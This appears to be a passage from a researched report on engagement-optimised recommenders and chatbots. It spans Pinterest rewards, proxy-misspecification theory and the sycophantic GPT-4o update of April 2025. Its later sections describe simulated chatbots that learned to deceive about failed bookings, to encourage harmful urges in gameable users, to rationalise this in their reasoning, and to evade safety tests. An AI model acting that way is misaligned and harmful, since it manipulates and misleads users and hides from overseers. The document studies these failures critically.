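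In a simulation, a basic version that accounted for only the next gap between sessions had an average gap of 2.00 days. Looking further ahead reduced this to 1.96, and adding the immediate rewards and other fixes reduced it to 1.89.

The effects on retention are also hard to measure. *SWIM* (2026) describes a one-week test of a new way to choose lists of videos, on 5% of the traffic of an app with over 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.351%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27% to 0.42%. A seven-day measure of retention rose by 0.048%, with an interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. Even with roughly 20 million people in the test, the engineers could tell little more than that retention had risen. Time in the app is therefore much more informative for engineers comparing many ideas.

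One response is to share the late reward among the earlier choices. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this by crediting each item recommended in a session with part of the user's later visit.

Another approach is to forecast the late reward before all of it has arrived. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep playing over 60 days, but a podcast released last week has no 60-day record. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from older podcasts how listening usually develops, then updates its forecast for the new podcast as each day's data come in and tracks how uncertain the forecast is. This method worked better than either waiting for the full result or relying on short-term signals, and Spotify now uses the idea in its main recommender.

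Retention is observed late, so the most common response is to reward a more frequent signal that predicts it. That reward is a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for value to the user.

### Pinterest's session reward

People use Pinterest to browse images called Pins. Tapping a Pin opens a larger view, known as a closeup, and people often continue from there to related Pins. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe a system that gives a Pin credit for what the user does afterwards:

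$$R_t=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma^{i-1}\sum_a w_a\,\mathbb{1}[A_{t+i}=a]$$

$A_{t+i}$ is the user's action *i* steps after the Pin, *n* is the number of steps left in the session, and $w_a$ is the weight on an action such as saving, downloading or taking a screenshot. 𝟙 equals 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and weights of 1, a Pin followed by a save at the third step and a download at the fifth has a reward of 0.9² + 0.9⁴ = 1.47.

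Pinterest calculates this sum from its logs and uses it as a reward to train ordinary ranking models, rather than to train a policy by reinforcement learning. Typically, it adds a prediction of the reward to the ranking score. Staff tune the weights to raise retention while keeping immediate engagement steady. Because opening more Pins doesn't increase the reward by itself, this method encourages long sessions less than a reward for minutes would, though a longer session still gives users more chances to save Pins.

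To choose which signals to reward, Wang and colleagues looked at people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the two weeks before a given day. About 4% of them used it on at least three days in each of the two weeks after. The researchers used a model to identify this group from their activity on that day, starting with 174 measures. It did moderately well, scoring 0.65–0.70 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

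Some signals changed sign depending on how the researchers measured them. They first ranked the day's activity against the user's own history. They then controlled for exposure by dividing actions by the number of Pins shown and subtracting the user's normal rate:

| Signal | Link with later use, by rank | Link after controlling for exposure |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Light activity across many topics | + | − |
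| Clicks on Pins | + | − |
| Deep activity across many topics | + | + |
| Exploring related Pins | + | + |
| Saves | + | + |

For example, someone who normally clicks on 4 of 100 Pins might one day click on 8 of 400, which doubles their clicks but halves their click rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that such signals mostly reflect a lot of shallow browsing. But some of the sign changes could come from dividing by the number of Pins seen. If people who see many Pins in a day are more likely to come back, a low click rate will be associated with coming back even if clicks do no harm.

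The case for rewarding depth also relies on a link between longer sessions and faster return. After sessions of more than 20 minutes, the median user came back about 2.7 hours sooner than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues say that this evidence is observational. Someone with a free day may have long sessions and short gaps between them whatever Pinterest shows them. In Chai's experiment, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most also raised retention the least.

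Pinterest also penalises closeups that the user quickly abandons without doing anything useful afterwards. The first version set the limit at one second for everyone. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer measurement period, engagement and retention got worse among less regular users. For them, the chance of a useful action started to rise at around half a second, so Pinterest had probably been penalising some closeups that interested them. Pinterest cut the limit for these users to 0.5 seconds, and in a month-long test the trends were positive for both regular and less regular users. Total time spent rose by 0.35%, and people hid and reported fewer Pins.

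In the A/B test of the main session reward, which was based on downloads and screenshots, "successful sessions" rose by 0.36% and total time by 0.10%. A session counts as successful if the user does at least one of several things, including searching or opening a closeup, so someone who searches for a lamp, finds nothing they like and leaves has had a successful session. All the reported outcomes measure engagement or retention, and none comes from asking users whether their time was well spent, though saves and downloads are plausible signs that people found something they wanted.

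A reward can also raise engagement without bringing in more people. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) tested another Pinterest reward, this one for returning to saved Pins, with about 12 million people in each group. Over two months, total time per user rose 0.39%, while the number of people spending any time rose only 0.01%.

### When the long run reverses the short run

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from industry, about how well short experiments predict long-term results. On social media, a ranking change's effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, it reaches only about 15% of its final size by the end of a seven-day test.

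The experts nevertheless agreed that short- and long-run effects usually have the same sign. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports lower figures for how well Netflix could forecast long-term results from short-term data. Netflix would have launched 79% of the changes that the forecasts favoured if it had used two months of data, and the forecasts identified 65% of all the changes it would have launched on that basis. The forecasting method assumes that the whole long-term effect passes through the short-term measures. If a feed slowly wears people out without changing their first two weeks of clicks, the forecast will miss it.

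The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first and was higher a year later. Facebook also switched off some quality terms, including its penalty for clickbait, for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years.

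In these cases a longer horizon favoured the product that users probably preferred. Extra notifications raise the reward now but make people more likely to leave later, and a company that looks only a week ahead doesn't count the later effect. A high γ can therefore justify either better content or stronger tricks for keeping people, depending on which lowers the exit probability more easily.

Goodhart's law also applies to short-run proxies for retention. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days.

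## Why the highest-scoring system can leave users worse off

Suppose the benefit of a session grows with the square root of its length, and each minute would be worth half a point to the user if they spent it elsewhere. A session of *T* minutes then has a net value of

$$V(T)=4\sqrt{T}-\frac{T}{2}$$

| Minutes | Benefit | Value of the time elsewhere | Net value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
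| 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 36 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 64 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 50 | −10 |

Net value peaks at 16 minutes, where the benefit of one more minute equals its downside. At 64 minutes, the user is no better off than if they had not opened the app. The time term still rises in every row of the table. If the sessions in a company's logs last between 4 and 16 minutes, longer ones are better for the user, but the logs contain no evidence about what happens at 64 minutes.

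A user in full control would close the app after 16 minutes, so the curve doesn't show that a company can keep anyone for 64. The argument is incomplete without an explanation of why people stay too long.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who refills the empty bowl may be giving guests what they want or making it harder for them to stop eating. Like a well-meaning host, the company in their model wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay, so the failures below don't depend on greed.

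In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self moves on to the next with probability *p*, the "moreishness" of the content, without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability *q*, the "span". Each item also takes time that would be worth *W* if spent elsewhere.

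A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and yields *v* − *W* for each one. An unwanted part follows for as long as the impulse keeps winning. It lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives the expected number of items *N* and the expected value *V*:

$$\mathbb{E}[N]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[V]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

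The reflective self can foresee all this, and doesn't open the app if the expected value is negative.

Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The company then makes the feed more moreish and changes nothing else:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
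| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while their value to the user falls to zero, and then the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, engagement always peaks where that value reaches zero.

The company could also have reached 20 items by raising *q* to 0.95 with *p* at zero, which would have made the session worth 20. An A/B test comparing average session length would score the two changes equally.

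Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises from 2 to 3 as *p* rises from 0 to 1, the value of a session climbs from 10 to 14.7 as its length grows from 10 items to about 12, then falls to zero at about 30 items. Much as with minutes, engagement is a good guide to value only at first.

The most engaging content can be worse for users than other available content even when they never act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. Suppose *p* = 0 and the user's time is otherwise worth 1 per part. A tutorial in ten parts worth 2 each gives the user a net value of 10, while one in twenty parts worth 1.3 each gives only 6. The user would still willingly watch all twenty parts, because each is worth more than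 the alternative use of the time.

This problem is probably the more important one for chatbots. A feed plays the next video if the user does nothing, but a chatbot user has to write a message for each turn, which gives them a chance to reflect and stop.

### When a longer session is a good sign

The same model shows when a company can take a long session as a sign of a good one. Suppose a session had *t* items, of which the user wanted the first *k*. The wanted part continued *k* − 1 times and the unwanted part *t* − *k* times, so the probability of this split is

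$$q^{k-1}(1-q)\,p^{t-k}(1-p)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{k}$$

If *q* is larger than *p*, splits with many wanted items are more likely, and very long sessions consist mostly of wanted items. If *p* is larger, the average number of wanted items levels off at *p*/(*p* − *q*) as sessions get longer. If they are equal, about half the items are wanted, so a longer session is worth more only if *v* is more than twice *W*.

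Here is a case where impulse outlasts interest, with *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.9, *v* = 3 and *W* = 1:

| Items in the session | Wanted items, on average | Value to the user |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 8.6 | −14.1 |

With *q* and *p* swapped, a session of 40 items contains about 32 wanted ones and is worth 57. A company that logs 40 items therefore needs other evidence to tell whether that is a good result. The number of users also helps, because a more moreish feed drives away people who have better uses for their time.

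The model is limited because it assumes that every item comes from the same mix, that users correctly predict how a session will go, and that using the app doesn't form a habit or change what they like. It also treats the reflective self's view as the user's true interest. Someone who enjoyed the "unwanted" half of the evening could fairly object that this enjoyment should count, and counting it would shrink the loss.

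### Failing to learn what people like

Even a feed that doesn't tempt anyone can serve people badly if it never collects evidence of what they like. Suppose 90% of users prefer popular videos and 10% prefer niche ones. A screen of popular videos gets a click from 90% of the majority and 60% of the niche fans, or 87% of all users. A mixed screen gets a click from 85% of the majority and 90% of the niche fans, or 85.5% of all users. A ranker that maximizes only clicks on the next screen will keep showing popular videos, and the niche fans will keep clicking on videos they only half like.

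Now suppose clicks on the mixed screen reveal which group a person belongs to. The feed can then show niche fans what they prefer, which raises overall clicks by 3 percentage points on every later screen. Even with only one later screen, this gain outweighs the 1.5 points lost on the mixed screen if γ is above 0.5. A longer horizon helps users here, but only because people click more on what they value more. If niche fans clicked on popular videos just as often while enjoying them less, showing them niche videos instead would not increase clicks.

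### Reading value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate impulse from value by looking at when people come back. They assume that every session makes further visits more likely for a while. Gratification has an effect that fades quickly, and real usefulness has one that fades slowly. The rate of visits at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{s<t}\left[a_s\,b\,e^{-b(t-s)}+c_s\,d\,e^{-d(t-s)}\right]$$

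μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all past sessions, where *s* is the time of each. A session triggers an average of $a_s$ extra visits through impulse and $c_s$ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate *b* and the usefulness effect at a slower rate *d*.

In most of their simulations, *b* is 4 and *d* is 1. If the unit of time is a day, 63% of the impulsive extra visits happen within six hours, compared with 22% of the useful ones. A label for users who come back within six hours, like the one Meta's engineers used, would therefore catch almost three times as large a share of the impulsive visits as of the useful ones. After a full day, only 2% of the impulsive visits are still to come, compared with 37% of the useful ones.

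Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a company can recover the separate effects of impulse and usefulness if they fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. The proof also assumes that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is untrue of any feed that updates after each visit. In the simulations, ranking by the recovered usefulness gave users the highest value available. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and usefulness gave only about half as much once the two were even slightly opposed.

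The method needs a lot of data. One experiment used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person opening an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. Pooling data from similar users would help. The method also could not tell the two effects apart when they faded equally fast.

This work suggests that retention is a better signal than time spent, though still not a safe one. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a company could maximise daily active users by making each session gratifying enough to trigger the next. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which someone keeps coming back however bad the sessions are.

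### What the reward leaves out

Counts of actions, minutes and turns don't measure users' sleep. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises an objective that omits something people care about. Its example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5.

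Suppose the designers reward only revenue and quality, because these are easier to measure. The system starts with 3 for each of them and 6.4 for each of the others:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Rewarded total | True total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As long as any diversity remains, the system can give up a little of it for more revenue, so a system that maximizes its score leaves none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a harsher general result, in which the true total eventually falls below any given level. It requires that some omitted attribute can fall low enough, and that pushing any attribute to an extreme is either impossible or not worth the resulting loss in the others. In the example, the attributes can't go below zero, which limits the damage.

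The result applies to an engagement reward to the extent that engagement competes with what the reward omits. Time spent on an app late at night replaces sleep almost minute for minute, while liking a friend's photo displaces very little. A poorly designed feed may also be able to improve on every measure before any trade-off begins. The proof also assumes that the system can fully maximize its objective, but users can limit engagement by closing the app.

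Changing the proxy over time can prevent the loss. In the example, rewarding revenue and quality is right until all four attributes reach 5, because those two are scarcer until then. After that, the designers should stop or reward something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates can keep improving the true total if they are frequent enough. Facebook made one such update when it cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, but this depended on staff noticing a problem that the reward did not measure.

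A proxy can also fail badly when it responds to everything people care about, but only crudely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this in reply to an objection it attributes to Neth, that real proxies seldom ignore an attribute completely and may instead be crude in this way. In one of the paper's examples, a system controls two railway switches. Its values match the humans' for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash, so with enough optimisation it will choose that setting.

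The theorems show that a proxy can pass a given test of accuracy and still be disastrous, but not that a typical proxy would be. A proxy that undervalued one good outcome might do no harm. Still, adding a rough term for sleep to a feed's reward would not by itself make the reward safe to maximise.

### Correlations that break under optimisation

A company might argue that engagement is a good enough reward because it correlates with well-being in the company's data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how far such a correlation can be trusted. They start from a base policy, such as the chatbot a company already runs, under which the proxy (here, engagement) and the true reward (well-being) have a correlation of *r*. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the base policy.

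One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which self-driving cars were trained to raise average speed. Speed seemed a sensible proxy because higher average speed normally goes with shorter journeys. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps stuck.

For a new policy that raises the proxy by *g*, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward}\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

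Both gains are in standard deviations of the step-by-step rewards under the base policy. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. It gives heavy weight to behaviour that was rare under the old policy. If the share of a chatbot's replies that end with a question rises from 20% to 29% and nothing else changes, *D* is 0.05. If instead the share that withhold half the answer rises from 1% to 10%, *D* is 0.82. Both shares rise by nine percentage points, but *D* is 16 times as large in the second case because the old logs contain so little evidence about that behaviour.

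If *r* is 0.6 and engagement rises by 0.2 standard deviations in each case, the true reward must rise by at least 0.03 with the extra questions. With the withheld answers, the lower bound on the change is −0.87, so users could be much worse off. If the new chatbot does something the old one never did, *D* is infinite and the logs provide no lower bound.

In all five simulated tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, training on the proxy without restraint produced a lower true reward than the base policy did. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the true score fell from the base policy's −73,000 to −599,000. When training penalised departures from the base policy, the score rose to about −48,000 instead.

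The theorem covers any weighted mix of actions, minutes and turns. But to use the bound, a company would have to estimate *r*, which requires measuring well-being. The proxy was supposed to make that measurement unnecessary. None of the five tasks involved people using an app.

### The case that users and markets correct the reward

All these results need some gap between what people do and what is good for them, and defenders of engagement can reasonably ask how large the gap is. Suppose users do stop when another minute isn't worth it, and the company can change only the quality of the content. Replace the 4 in the opening formula with a quality *m*:

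$$V(T)=m\sqrt{T}-\frac{T}{2}$$

The user now stops at *m*² minutes and gains *m*²/2. Raising *m* from 4 to 5 lengthens the session from 16 minutes to 25 and raises its value from 8 to 12.5. The value is always half the number of minutes, so the company can get more of the user's time only by giving the user more value. In this case the company loses nothing by maximising minutes.

Some evidence suggests that systems built on people's choices benefit them. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings produced substantial welfare gains compared with showing everyone the bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. The experiment measured welfare as consumer surplus, which economists usually infer from people's choices. The result is therefore good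 evidence that personalisation helps people find what they choose, but weaker evidence that those choices are good for them.

Users can also train the algorithm. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage but impulsively how long to continue. The algorithm learns from their behaviour and maximises engagement. If a tempting video holds someone for 20 minutes and a more rewarding one for 5, the person must engage with tempting videos less than a quarter of the time they appear to make the rewarding kind the better choice for the algorithm.

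Users can steer the algorithm by giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that people who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile, while those who don't will end up with recommendations that serve the algorithm's objective. They may have to look a long way ahead, especially when many other users like the tempting content. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, substantially reduces how far ahead they need to look. This suggests that buttons like "Not interested" could help, although most Kuaishou users didn't press such a button once in a month.

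Users' ability to leave also protects them, but it sets only a minimum for how well an app must serve them. In the model of *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), people visit more often when recommendations are good enough and drift away when they aren't. Their interest also declines with extended use, so a company that cares about long-run engagement has a reason to suggest a break. But a user whose only choice is to take the app or leave it will accept any session shorter than 64 minutes on the opening curve, because the session is still worth more than nothing.

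Competition can raise that minimum. If a rival offers sessions worth 6, a company with the same curve can hold users for at most 36 minutes. If the rival offers 8, even a company that cares only about time has to offer exactly 16 minutes, the length that is best for the user.

But people also consider who else is on an app when they choose one. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models users who also care how many others are on a platform, and those who care most tend to pick the larger platform over the better one. Suppose being where their friends are is worth 6 points to someone. If a rival offers an 8-point session, the larger platform needs to offer only a 2-point session to keep that person, so it can hold them for about 56 minutes.

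Competition can also discourage platforms from removing addictive features. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) treats addictive design as a coordination problem, because a platform that drops infinite scroll on its own risks losing engagement and advertising to rivals that keep it. That is the paper's argument for banning such features instead of fining companies for them. The argument depends on users drifting towards the more addictive product. If they instead chose the product they would prefer on reflection, dropping the feature could win customers.

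Recent theory on AI services is similarly mixed. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) considers users who can draw on several platforms at once. Having more platforms improves the best option available, but each platform can distort its reports about what it offers. If nothing checks the credibility of these reports, there is an equilibrium in which every platform distorts them as much as it can, though the paper does not show that platforms would reach it.

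*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) compares advertising and subscriptions as ways to fund AI answer services. It finds that the design that earns the most is also best for welfare unless the difference in revenue is small. However, its measure of welfare includes the company's earnings and caps how much users can gain or lose, so a large enough difference in revenue will outweigh any harm to users. The finding is therefore weak evidence that profitable designs are good for users.

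### When maximising engagement is enough

Putting these arguments together, the most engaging system will also be the best one for users if:

- People stop when they would want to on reflection, even after the system has changed to keep them longer.
- Extra use comes from better content or replies, and not from taking longer to deliver the same thing.
- People take later costs and benefits, such as tiredness the next day, into account when they decide whether to stay.
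- The company predicts engagement accurately for the new system, over a long enough period to include people who leave.

Small departures from the first two conditions do only limited damage. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if *p* never exceeds a small number α, and the value per item always lies within β of some typical value $v_0$, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta N^{*}+\frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

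where $N^{*}$ is the expected number of items under the content that is best for the user. With α and β both 0.05, a typical value of 2 and ten items, the loss is at most 1.1 out of roughly 10. But if the value per item can vary by 0.5 in either direction, the possible loss grows to about 10. A feed that mixes friends' news, jokes and political arguments probably varies at least that much.

A music app that plays the album someone asked for comes close to meeting all four conditions. An autoplaying feed at midnight probably doesn't, because stopping takes effort and the harm isn't felt until the next morning. A chatbot that charges by the message doesn't either, if explaining how to reset a router in five messages earns five times as much as explaining it in one.

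## What systems learn to do when trained or selected on these signals

A feed or chatbot can score well by giving people what they already want, or by changing what they want. Suppose a news app has thousands of articles about football and a few dozen about local planning. A reader with a mild interest in both will run out of planning articles within a week, but one who becomes a devoted football fan may keep clicking for years. Those clicks add just as much to the engagement reward whether the reader was already a fan or became one through the app.

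Everything people read changes them a little, and much of that change is welcome. But training on long-run engagement may favour whichever changes make people easier to engage, whether or not those changes are good for them.

### Recommenders that shift people's tastes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates this second route. It represents each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match, zero when they are at right angles, and negative beyond that. Users partly adapt their tastes to the content they expect to see. Their tastes all start near 130°, but users with tastes around 80° or 270° choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

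The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only, and used reinforcement learning to train another to maximise long-run engagement. They then scored the items users chose against the users' tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Scored by current tastes | Scored by initial tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
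|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender raised engagement by 31%, but its content would have been worthless to users by their original tastes. A company would see only the engagement figures in the first column, where this recommender clearly does best. The short-sighted recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so setting γ to zero doesn't remove the problem.

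The penalty in the last row worked well but reduced engagement by about 30%. It also discourages changes that people would welcome, such as learning to like jazz, and it requires estimating users' tastes, because no company can observe them. When the researchers estimated tastes with a model trained on users' choices, the long-run recommender scored 1.28 by initial tastes instead of −0.08. It still ranked below the penalised version overall, but it looked less harmful than it was.

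Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, offer a test for this kind of behaviour. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's later preferences.

Their simulated recommender picks 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing loosely on research into polarisation, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. Each right-wing article shown to a left-wing user therefore raises that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles later, up to a limit of 75%.

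Q-learning produced a three-stage strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leaning. For the next quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and for the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they liked.

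Rough arithmetic explains the middle stage. By showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones, the recommender loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks. It recovers that loss over fifteen later left-wing articles if the chance of a click rises from 40% to 56%, and any further rise gives it a net gain in clicks.

The gain in clicks was small, however. A simple policy that chose at random for the first ten articles, then stuck to the source with the best click rate, got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy anyway. A more hopeful reading is that, at least in this toy model, a company could forbid the tactic and lose few clicks.

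In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a user whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort adds to an accumulating harm. They compared agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement learned to give immediate relief without improving the underlying loneliness. A chatbot that consoles someone every night about a quarrel with their sister may get more conversations than one that persuades them to phone her.

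In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rule for how users change. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting where reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to manipulate. The simulations are good evidence that a system trained in the ordinary way can learn to exploit such a rule without being told it. They can't establish that real people follow the rule, or that a real recommender could detect its own influence among everything else that changes people's tastes. The Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues suggests that real users may also be much harder to polarise than simulated ones.

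### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for similar behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

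They tried four situations in which a harmful reply could win approval:

| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about an urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
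| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger Gemma 2 models from Google, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed them.

Not everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, so the researchers next made only some users "gameable" and had the rest approve of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the others properly. It could tell the two groups apart by background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the user descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

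The reward favors this outcome because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of 98% of users, while distinguishing the two groups wins approval from both. Treating the groups differently also makes the fault hard to find, since someone who reads 50 random therapy conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no gameable user.

The safeguards did less than the researchers expected. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful advice in therapy. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public safety tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original model on these tests, and when only 2% of users were gameable, their scores did not differ.

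Williams and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

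Reading the chatbot's written reasoning would not have reliably exposed the problem either. When the researchers let a trained therapy chatbot reason before replying, its reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as being for the user's good.

No real people took part, and the conversations had only one or two exchanges. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful. So the study provides evidence about short-term approval, but little about systems that plan over a long conversation.

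Training on engagement would also create an incentive to target people. Some people will reply or come back for reasons that do them no good, and a chatbot could learn to recognise them in the same way. It would also have more data to learn from, because companies log replies and return visits from everyone, while only some users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

A chatbot rewarded for turn count would probably learn different tactics from one rewarded for approval, though. A false booking confirmation may get a thumbs-up and end the conversation, so it would add little to a reward based on turn count. Casting doubt on the trip could produce several more turns. Provocation can lose approval but still draw a reply, as BlenderBot's controversial messages did.

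### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a widely used chatbot becoming sycophantic. OpenAI trained the update partly on user approval, then used approval and return visits to decide whether to release it.

On the training side, OpenAI suspects that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the failure, in combination with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a simpler explanation. It reports that staff who examined the failure concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

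Selection was a separate step. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Staff later called the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company.

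HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Managers released it anyway. OpenAI says it had to choose between expert testers' subjective doubts and positive results from evaluations and users, and it now describes its decision to go with the positive results as "the wrong call".

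The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some felt the model was "slightly" off. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but the employees' version makes the decision look worse. Either way, OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block a launch, while its competitor Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

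The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), it also praised a user who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

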